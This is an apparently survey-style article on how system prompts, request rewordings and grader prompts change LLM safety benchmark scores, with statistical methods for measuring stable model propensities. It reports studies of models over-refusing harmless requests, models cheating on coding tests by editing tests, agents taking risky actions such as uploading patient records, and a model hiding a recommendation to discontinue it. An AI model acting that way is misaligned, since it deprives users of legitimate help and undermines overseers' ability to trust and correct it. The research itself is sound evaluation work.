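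When models talk to each other, each model's behavior also depends on the other speaker. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a style recognizable as that model's, whatever the topic. This also happened without assigned sides, and selected debates ended similarly when repeated. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's style, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners toward its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself could therefore see a consistent style that changes once the agent works with another company's model.

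## System prompts and safety benchmark scores

A model that passed a safety benchmark under one system prompt often runs under a different one. Many of these benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A new system prompt can raise this refusal rate, but a higher rate isn't always an improvement, because the model may also refuse more harmless requests.

### Two things in one refusal rate

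HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, contains 400 requests for harmful help. A grader judges whether each response gave the help. Another benchmark, XSTest, has 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 that are unsafe. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and fail every harmless request in XSTest.

A refusal rate on harmful requests therefore mixes how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones with how willing it is to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, offers a way to pull these apart. Imagine that every request gets a score for how harmful it seems, and that the model refuses when the score is above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so the model makes some mistakes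 wherever the threshold is. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, two refusal rates are enough to calculate how far apart the groups are (discriminability, d′) and where the threshold is (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) ÷ 2

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and FA (for "false alarms") is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often has a d′ of 0. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

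Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.56 and its criterion (c) is 0. A new system prompt then raises the refusal rate for unsafe requests to 95%. If d′ is unchanged, the refusal rate for safe requests rises to about 18% and c falls to about −0.36. The model looks safer on a benchmark with only unsafe requests, but it is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. If it had still refused only 10% of safe requests, d′ would have risen to about 2.93.

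Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends partly on how common harmful requests are in real traffic. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the prompt in this example prevents five harmful answers and makes the model refuse about 780 more harmless requests.

Discriminability (d′) measures what a model does, which can differ from what it recognizes. Answering a harmful request lowers d′ in the same way whether the model recognized the danger or missed it.

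### Changing the system prompt and keeping the requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models. They kept the benchmark requests fixed and varied the system prompt, using eight families of prompts that each gave the model a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking about unclear requests
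- relying on sufficient evidence
- putting higher-priority instructions first
- ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text
- offering safe alternatives
- treating harmful text as material to analyze

Each family had three levels of clarity. For example, a vague refusal prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one described what to refuse, and the clearest kind also explained what to do in uncertain cases. With three wordings at each level, there were 72 system prompts. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest with each prompt.

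The table shows each factor's partial eta squared, the share of the variation it explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Discriminability, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

System prompts changed the criterion (c) far more than discriminability (d′). All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the direct-answer prompts, with an average c of 0.30 compared with 0.55. With the refusal prompts, a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the experiment, would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, compared with 74% and 4% with the direct-answer prompts. Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse, while average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

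Discriminability (d′) was slightly lower under the evidence prompts, averaging 2.25 compared with 2.46 under the direct-answer prompts. This difference of 0.21 is not directly comparable to the 0.25 difference in the criterion (c), because the two measures use different scales. A change of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d′ can come from moving each by about 0.1 in opposite directions.

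Despite these averages, a system prompt might still make one model better at telling requests apart. System prompts raised d′ in some models and lowered it in others, and the statistical analysis treated such differences as unexplained variation. A developer who needs to know the effect on one model would have to test that model separately.

The choice of model explained most of the variation in both discriminability (d′) and the criterion, partly because the models were so different. On the same 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. The choice of model would matter less among models of similar ability.

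The evidence on frontier models is limited. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so a different response to one of them changes H by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's estimated d′ of 4.08 and Claude's of 2.88 are therefore weak evidence that Gemini is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The main pattern is better supported, because prompt family still explained more of the variation in the criterion (0.215) than in discriminability (0.060) when the researchers used only those 28 requests for every model.

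### What counted as a refusal

The grader, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, sorted each response into one of six categories based on the response alone. To check the labels, a human rater categorized 105 responses from the three frontier models. The human's labels matched the grader's on 72 of them (69%), with a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the disagreement was about responses that the rater classed as safe help, such as declining to reproduce a long book excerpt and offering a summary. The automated labels matched the rater's on only five of these 27 responses, and six of the 27 were labeled as refusals. The automated labels matched the rater's on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater classed as refusals. So the labels are more trustworthy for the signal detection analysis than the overall figure suggests, though they are far from perfect. A single rater is also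 a limited check, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the rater had sometimes applied the categories inconsistently.

Even with perfect labels, sorting responses into only refusals and non-refusals can be misleading. Prompts that told models to ask about unclear requests raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. The signal detection analysis counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so H falls when a model asks what someone intends instead of refusing an unsafe request, even though the model has given no harmful help.

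The tested prompts were also simpler than most real ones. Each had one priority, while a company's system prompt may combine dozens of rules with product information and search results. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings extend to such prompts or to agents.

### Harmful requests in other wordings

A stricter system prompt tends to make models refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe. Rewording the requests has a less uniform effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four others intended to preserve its meaning. The models' average rates of unsafe responses mostly changed by only a few points, and most of the statistically significant changes were decreases. No single rewording produced the most unsafe responses in every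 model.

But the requests that got unsafe responses varied with the wording. Depending on the model, 5–13% of requests got a safe response with the standard wording and an unsafe one with at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely to 15% of requests with the standard wording and to 28% with at least one of the five.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether repeating the standard wording would also have produced some of these failures by chance. They ran each standard request five times at temperature 0 on two of the models and found none of the additional failures, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text. Changes in meaning don't explain much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28% fell only to 26% when the researchers left out rewordings that seemed to have lost the harmful intent.

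As testers add wordings, the share of requests that a model fails in at least one wording can rise but not fall. This share is therefore better evidence of whether a model can fail on a request than of how often it will.

Models were also inconsistent on harmless requests, answering 6–18% of the 250 in XSTest with the standard wording but refusing them with another. This range isn't directly comparable to the one for harmful requests because the two sets covered different topics. Still, the results suggest that rewording turns some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, which would help explain why the averages changed so little.

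The finding that repetition revealed nothing may not apply to other models or settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of several temperatures. At temperature 0, 5–12% of requests received different labels on different runs, and at temperature 1, 13–24% did. These percentages are higher partly because Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full compliance) and counted any change between them, while Zhou and colleagues counted only changes from safe to unsafe. Errors by the judging model also caused some of the changes. Even so, testers looking for rare failures in a product that runs above temperature 0 have good reason to repeat requests as well as reword them.

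### The threshold inside the grader

The grader in a safety test must also apply a threshold, and the grader's own prompt can change that threshold. Capability tests have the same problem.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 different prompts. The prompts all defined harm the same way but differed in whether the grader had to assess each claim separately, whether it was described as an expert, and how the instructions were worded.

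DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% under one prompt to 37.5% under another. Most of this range came from wording alone, since prompts with the same grading method and the same kind of role still differed by up to 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%, possibly because it gave fewer borderline responses.

Rankings were much steadier. Zhang measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order under two prompts minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, which means that roughly one of the 15 pairs formed by the six models changed order in a typical comparison of two prompts. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, but models in the middle often swapped places. For example, GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and safer under others. When Zhang divided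 the prompts among three grading models, average agreement fell to 0.74.

Copyright requests accounted for much of the instability. Their harmful-response rate varied by 40 points between prompts, compared with about five points or less for every other category, including cybercrime and chemical and biological harm. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. In Larsen's more detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's label also changed most between runs on copyright requests. It is often unclear whether a paraphrase or short excerpt of a protected work counts as harmful, and the overall rate combines these cases with much clearer ones.

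Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so we can't tell whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth. But the results show that comparing harm rates from two benchmarks is risky if their grader prompts differ, even when they define harm the same way.

### Instructions in agentic safety tests

Agentic safety tests often measure whether a model does something its user wouldn't want while working on an ordinary task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Each task has a written specification and automatic tests, at least one of which contradicts the specification. The specification might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A model could cheat by editing the test or adding a special case for 7.

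On tasks that each required a single function, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one, which told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instruction told models to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating might reflect a reasonable guess about which demand mattered more. That can't be the whole explanation, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instruction didn't mention passing the tests.

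This instruction did not significantly reduce success on the original, solvable tasks, so it seems to have made GPT-5 better at telling flawed tests from valid ones. But GPT-5 may already have been able to spot the flawed tests, in which case the instruction only changed how it responded to them.

The effect was much smaller on harder tasks that involved several files. A stricter instruction lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate further, from 54% to 9%, while Claude's fell much less. As a result, GPT-5 cheated more than Claude under both instructions without this option, but less with it.

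Coding tests with deliberate contradictions are unusual. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents on more ordinary office work, in scenarios where nobody asked for anything harmful. In one, an assistant that summarizes patient records in an overcrowded hospital could work faster by uploading them to an outside service. On average, agents took a risky action in 21% of scenarios.

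Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 various harmless personas in 400 of the scenarios. It took risky actions 17% of the time when they described it as risk-averse and 25.75% when they described it as risk-tolerant. Changing temperature and another sampling setting had less effect, and the rate stayed between 18.5% and 20.5%. Instructions therefore seem to have affected GPT-4.1's behavior more than the sampling settings did, although a difference of a point or two between personas could easily be chance.

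A system prompt telling GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behavior lowered its rate of risky actions only from 20% to 17%. The model stopped taking the risky action in about 8% of scenarios but started taking it in another 5%. Some of these changes probably came from random sampling rather than the prompt. Even so, a lower average doesn't guarantee that a safety instruction has made every situation safer.

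The most systematic test of instructions comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where they could act against people's wishes. In one workplace, a model chose which messages a chief executive would see and could hide a recommendation to discontinue the model. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the situation, including several kinds of instruction.

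Some of the largest effects on misbehavior came from giving the model a goal, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently or consult someone. A conflict between the model's goal and the humans' goals also had a large effect. Where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misbehavior in 92% of cases, across many models and workplaces.

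The researchers emphasize these changes rather than the rates. In early versions of the tests they typically saw no misbehavior, so they adjusted the scenarios until some appeared. The resulting rates depend heavily on that adjustment and can't be applied to ordinary office work. The adjustment probably has less effect on whether an instruction raises or lowers the rates, although the researchers caution that even their relative results might not carry over to more natural settings.

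### Which results survived

Rates of refusal and misbehavior changed when the instructions changed. Anyone who reports such a rate should therefore include the system prompt, and a company that writes a new prompt needs to measure the rate again on both harmless and harmful requests.

Discriminability was much more stable in the one experiment that measured it directly. Changing the prompt family shifted its average by about 0.2, while the open-weight models differed from each other by as much as 2. A large difference in discriminability between two models is therefore likely to persist under another simple system prompt, but a small one may not.

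Some effects also had the same direction across models, so a developer can reasonably expect a prompt that emphasizes refusal to produce more refusals, but cannot predict how many more. Model rankings are less reliable. Large gaps between models persisted when only the grader's wording changed, but adding the option to ask for human help reversed the order of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because one model used that option much more than the other.

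## Inferring a stable propensity from varied situations

A model whose refusal rate changes with its instructions may still have a stable propensity. An outgoing person talks more at a party than at a funeral, but probably says more than a shy person at both. If something similar is true of models, testers could estimate a propensity from some situations and use it to predict behavior in others.

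### The person-situation debate

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have stable traits. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behavior in one situation usually predicted their behavior in another poorly, with correlations that rarely exceeded about 0.3. Later experiments suggested that even trivial details could affect behavior. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics either questioned the experiments or revised the idea of a trait to allow for such effects.

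Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later described personality as a set of if-then patterns. One child may become aggressive when other children tease them but not when an adult scolds them, and another child may do the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average, but someone who knew their patterns could predict when each would become aggressive.

William Fleeson instead treated a trait as a distribution of momentary states, such as how outgoing someone is acting in a particular hour. People's states varied widely, but each person's average was very stable. We can't predict what someone will do this afternoon from their average, but we can predict a good deal about how they will act over a month. The average resembles prevalence, R(D), while a complete if-then profile would give r(c) for every kind of context.

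Language models can show a similar mix of stability and change. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, told agents to be high or low in a trait and put them in four kinds of conversation. A judging model generally gave the "high" agents higher scores, but the gap was smaller in a negotiation than in small talk. Irrelevant details can also affect models. When Shaw and colleagues put a short unpleasant story before clear-cut moral choices, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the moral option fell by about 30 percentage points. Most of the drop came from adding any story, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most nine points more than neutral ones did.

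### Measuring stability with the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people or, in this case, models:

ICC = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance within a model)

Suppose testers measure how often various models flatter users. The models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each model's rate varies around its own average from situation to situation with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variances are 100 and 400, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. If the testers measured each model in two randomly chosen situations, the two sets of results would correlate at only about 0.2. But averages over 16 situations would correlate at about 0.8 with averages over 16 others. Mischel's low correlations are therefore compatible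 with Fleeson's stable averages.

A low ICC doesn't prove that context causes most of the variation, because the variance within a model includes measurement error. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, used GPT-4o to score 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average ICC was about 0.27, and they concluded that context mattered two to three times as much as stable differences between people. But their two scoring methods correlated at 0.06 on average when measuring the same scale, so much of the variation could be measurement error.

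The ICC also treats shifts that all models share as instability. If every model flatters beginners 30 percentage points more often than experts, the ICC falls, even though the shift is easy to predict and leaves the models' ranking unchanged.

### A position and an interval

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a formal way to predict different behavior from one underlying propensity. The method has four steps:

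1. A language model reads each test item alongside a rubric and assigns it an interval, from b_l to b_u, of propensity values that favor success. The rubric's scale runs from −3 to +3.
2. The model being tested has a single position, θ (theta), on the same scale.
3. A bilogistic curve, which multiplies two S-shaped curves, links θ to the chance of success:

   P(success) = A × σ(s × (θ − b_l)) × σ(s × (b_u − θ))

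   where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The first σ lowers the chance of success when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second does so when it has too much.
4. Researchers find the value of θ that makes the recorded successes and failures most probable.

The steepness of the curve is s = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a basic steepness and r is half the width of the interval. The factor A = 1 ÷ σ(s × r)² makes the curve peak at 1. The chance of success is then close to 50% at either end of the interval.

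One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest expected value, $15. A higher θ means more risk aversion, and the interval runs from −3 to 1. If a is 1, a model with θ = −1 is certain to succeed, while one with θ = 1 succeeds about 54% of the time and one with θ = 2 about 17%. If the upper bound b_u were infinite, the second σ would equal 1 and the formula would become a standard model of capability, in which more ability never lowers the chance of success.

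The researchers created about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They gave 12 models system prompts that pushed each propensity to seven levels, from −3 to +3. The estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was the main exception, with only four models reaching 0.9.

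The method can therefore usually detect a tendency that a prompt creates. This also means θ describes a model together with its system prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt would need to estimate θ again.

To see whether propensities help predict performance on other tasks, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Some classifiers received only ratings of the 18 capabilities each question required, while others also received the question's propensity intervals. The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. One test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. Adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

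On six existing benchmarks, propensity intervals raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen in training. When it had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which was not statistically significant.

These gains are small, and they aren't a test of θ, because the classifiers used the questions' intervals rather than the models' estimated positions. The paper nevertheless concludes that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behavior on held-out tasks. A direct test would estimate θ from the questions about gambles, put it into the formula for a different task, such as managing investments, and compare the predicted success rate with the actual one.

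*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, can be used for such tests. It has 8,376 items covering 28 propensities in five groups (survival, needs, personality, influence and values). The items for each propensity span ten contexts, many of them high-risk, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Researchers could estimate a model's altruism from nine contexts and try to predict its choices in the tenth.

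The intervals still need work. GPT-4o wrote each item to fit an intended interval, and GPT-5.1 then assigned an interval without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. A one-level difference matters because neighboring types of item differ by only one level. The researchers did not use this check to estimate any model's θ.

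### When θ is more than a summary

Any set of answers has a best-fitting θ, just as any set of numbers has an average. To show that θ reflects a real propensity, researchers would need to predict behavior in situations they had not used to estimate it. It would also help if different ways of measuring the propensity, such as asking a model about itself and watching what it does, gave similar results.

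Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared several ways of predicting behavior across nine evaluations and 12 models. Each evaluation measured a behavior under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they recorded for each subject in the MMLU exam how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. A good method would predict which conditions produced more of the behavior, and so recover part of the model's if-then profile.

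| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's description of its own behavior | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The model's behavior in newly written scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' average behavior in the same conditions | 0.53 |

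The result for new scenarios varied widely, from 0.56 for scenarios in which an agent might blackmail someone or leak information to −0.15 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This is discouraging for generalizing from one set of situations to another. However, a language model wrote the new scenarios, so some of the failures may have occurred because the scenarios left out whatever triggered the behavior.

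The best guide to a model's behavior in a situation was how other models behaved in it, which suggests that many situations affect most models in similar ways. How much an individual propensity could explain depended on the evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model in a test of capability across subjects, but as much as 97% was in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. If two tests of a model agree, researchers should therefore check whether the tests would have agreed just as well for a different model.

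### Questionnaires and behavior

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure propensities, but their results often disagree with other measurements. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 versions of open models. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote free answers. The researchers used each kind of response to rank ten values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly the model's responses favored them.

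The rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for choices and free answers and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The models also completed a standard values questionnaire. The rankings from this questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.04 with those from free answers.

That last figure is weak evidence against stable values, because the questionnaire items didn't match the situations and the comparison covered only 14 of the 35 versions. The scoring model also found no values in nearly half of the free answers. The link between ratings and choices is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that scoring. In the ten versions that met all of the researchers' criteria, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half.

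Another possible explanation for the gap is that psychologists designed these questionnaires for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead uses 300 items written about behaviors typical of language models, such as refusing too much and adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and formed five traits, but across models they correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the models' writing.

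Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain this, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 would still have been possible despite it. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but its correlation was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this could be chance.

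The choice of grader also affected the result. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges might have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

A questionnaire can also produce consistent answers without measuring something that stays the same across contexts. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a personality test under neutral conditions hardly changed the scores, but describing a place or a life event in the prompt often did. For several of the places, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness, out of a maximum of 60.

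*Measure what Matters* (2025) favors an alternative that it considers closer to behavior: situational judgment tests, which describe a specific problem and ask what to do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) based such tests on the statements in a questionnaire, so that both covered the same traits. Self-descriptions still often failed to predict how 25 models ranked on the tests. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that a model described itself wrongly, since even an assertive model may stay quiet in a situation where nearly everyone would.

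The behavioral test can also be at fault. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) warns that many such tests lack independent evidence that they measure the intended trait, or themselves closely resemble questionnaires. Some studies that Blandfort and Pawar cite did find that stated preferences predicted behavior in particular settings. So a questionnaire may be useful for a specific purpose, but researchers need to check it against behavior first.

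### From answers to agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that even a good questionnaire would tell us little about agents. They regard situation-generalization as a problem for most benchmarks and direct most of their argument at scaffold-generalization, the step from a model's answers to its behavior as an agent. As their example of a model about to be replaced illustrates, an agent receives much messier information than a questionnaire contains. They describe three other differences:

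- **Outputs:** An agent builds its own plans out of small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction:** It responds to the results of its actions, so an early event can change what it does much later.
- **Internal processing:** Its software adds memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how the model reasons.

A questionnaire can predict a propensity only if the propensity stays the same across all four differences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that it does, partly because just rewording a question can change a model's answer. They also point out that asking a model how it would respond to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat its safety training) is very different from giving it one. For safety, a few bad actions can also outweigh an otherwise good record.

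A defender of propensities could accept all these differences. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that the same trait can lead to different actions in different situations. Agreeableness, for example, might lead someone to comfort a friend and compromise with a rival. In the bilogistic model, an agent's task would have its own interval, and researchers could use a θ estimated from simpler questions to predict how often the agent would succeed. If the predictions were accurate, it wouldn't matter that the agent's behavior looked nothing like its answers.

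Some evidence suggests that a single internal cause can affect behavior in many settings. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) identified features inside an 8-billion-parameter model that were related to five personality traits. Strengthening or weakening a feature shifted the matching trait across a separate set of situations and also changed the model's performance on social tasks. But the researchers set the feature's strength themselves, so their results don't show that this strength normally stays the same across situations.

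The reply is a good reason to test whether θ predicts what agents do, but not to assume the answer. Even an accurate θ would be more useful for predicting common behavior than a rare, dangerous action. Assigning an interval to an agent's task is also hard, because the annotator has to anticipate which of many possible actions matter. For example, an annotator could easily read the cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade without realizing that the task gave the model a chance to copy itself.

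## Averaging behavior over many contexts

A tester who can't predict how a model will act in a new situation may still be able to estimate the prevalence of misbehavior, its weighted average rate across contexts:

R(D) = Σ D(c) × r(c), summed over all contexts

D(c) is the share of use that takes place in context c. Suppose two companies are choosing between models X and Y, which misbehave at the following (invented) rates.

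| Context | Model X | Model Y | Share of use, company A | Share of use, company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.1% | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Long coding sessions | 2% | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| Unsupervised agent work | 20% | 1% | 1% | 20% |

At company A, model X would misbehave in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.47% of cases, less than half of Y's 1%. At company B, the same calculation gives 4.65%, more than four times Y's rate. Which model misbehaves less therefore depends on D. Averaging the three contexts in a benchmark also assumes a D, with a weight of one third for each. That would put X's rate at 7.4%, which is wrong for both companies.

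Software engineers have long used this kind of average. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies their methods to language models and calls D the operational profile. A classic study of IBM software found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of known faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability. Zhao also cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions are 80% like the first set and 20% like the second could expect about 84% accuracy, and a user with the opposite mix could expect about 62%.

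The test can use a different mix of contexts from D if the tester corrects for the difference afterwards. If company A's tester draws 999 cases at random from D, only about ten will involve agent work, and the estimate for model X will have a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Running 333 cases in each context and weighting each context's rate by its share of D lowers the standard error to 0.17 points. If the company's mix of work changes, the tester can also reweight the same three rates, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

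An average can hide how concentrated the risk is, so some researchers report the share of contexts that are risky. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that calculates bounds on a model's risk for each prompt and counts the prompt as risky if that risk passes a threshold. The paper reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in an adversarial privacy set were risky for each of five models, based on a sample of 300 prompts. This figure also depends on D, since ordinary users might rarely write such prompts.

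### Generalizability theory

Testers can rarely run every context, so they have to decide how many to sample and how often to repeat each one. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement, helps with this decision. It has three main concepts:

- The **object of measurement** is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as models.
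- **Facets** are the conditions that could have been different, such as contexts, runs and graders.
- **Variance components** measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the object, from each facet and from their interactions.

The object of measurement depends on the study's purpose. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, treats prompts as the object and models as a facet.

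For models tested in n_c contexts with n_r runs in each, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V_m / (V_m + V_mc/n_c + V_e/(n_c × n_r))

V_m is the variance between models' long-run averages. V_mc is the variance from contexts that favor some models over others, and V_e is the variance between runs. G is roughly the expected correlation between these scores and scores from a new, equally large sample of contexts.

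Suppose the three variances are 4, 4 and 8. One run in one context gives a G of 4/16, or 0.25. Twenty runs in that context raise G to 0.48, while one run in each of 20 contexts raises it to 0.87. Unlimited runs in a single context could not raise G above 0.5, because repetition does not reduce V_mc.

A test can rank models reliably but still be too imprecise to estimate how often each one misbehaves. G measures only the reliability of the ranking, because it leaves out shifts between contexts that all models share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) describes a second measure, the dependability coefficient, which counts these shifts as error. If they had a variance of 10 in the example above, the 20-context design would have a dependability of 0.78.

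Researchers first run a small study to estimate the variance components, then use the formula to compare designs for a larger one. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated data in which three models, given four wordings of the instructions, rate 120 requests written by English learners. Repeated ratings from the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly. But G was only 0.74 for a single rating, because other models and wordings would have ordered the requests differently. Averaging five ratings from the same model and wording raised G to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

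A small pilot study can be unreliable. With only three models in the simulation, the estimated variance in how harshly they rated was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.14. A pilot with three deployment contexts could leave similar doubt about how much context matters.

The tester also has to decide whether the tested conditions are a sample or all the conditions that matter. When Kishore treated the three models as the only raters that mattered, G for the largest single-run design rose from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure only supports a claim about ratings from those three models. Similarly, a company that uses a model for only three tasks doesn't need its results to generalize to a fourth.

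### Estimates for language models

Published estimates for language models differ greatly, partly because they divide up different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzed the safety benchmark AILuminate and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 models' ratings of transcripts of school mathematics lessons with how much the students learned.

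| Study and test | What the researchers divided up | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Variance of the average safety score | Choice of judging model 44%, test items 21%, judge–item interaction 17%, judge–prompt interaction 12% |
| Messing, MMLU | Variance of the average accuracy | Questions 80%, question–model interaction 11%, choice of model 7%, prompts 3% |
| Hardy and Kim, lesson ratings | Squared gap between ratings and learning gains | Choice of model and prompt 15% |

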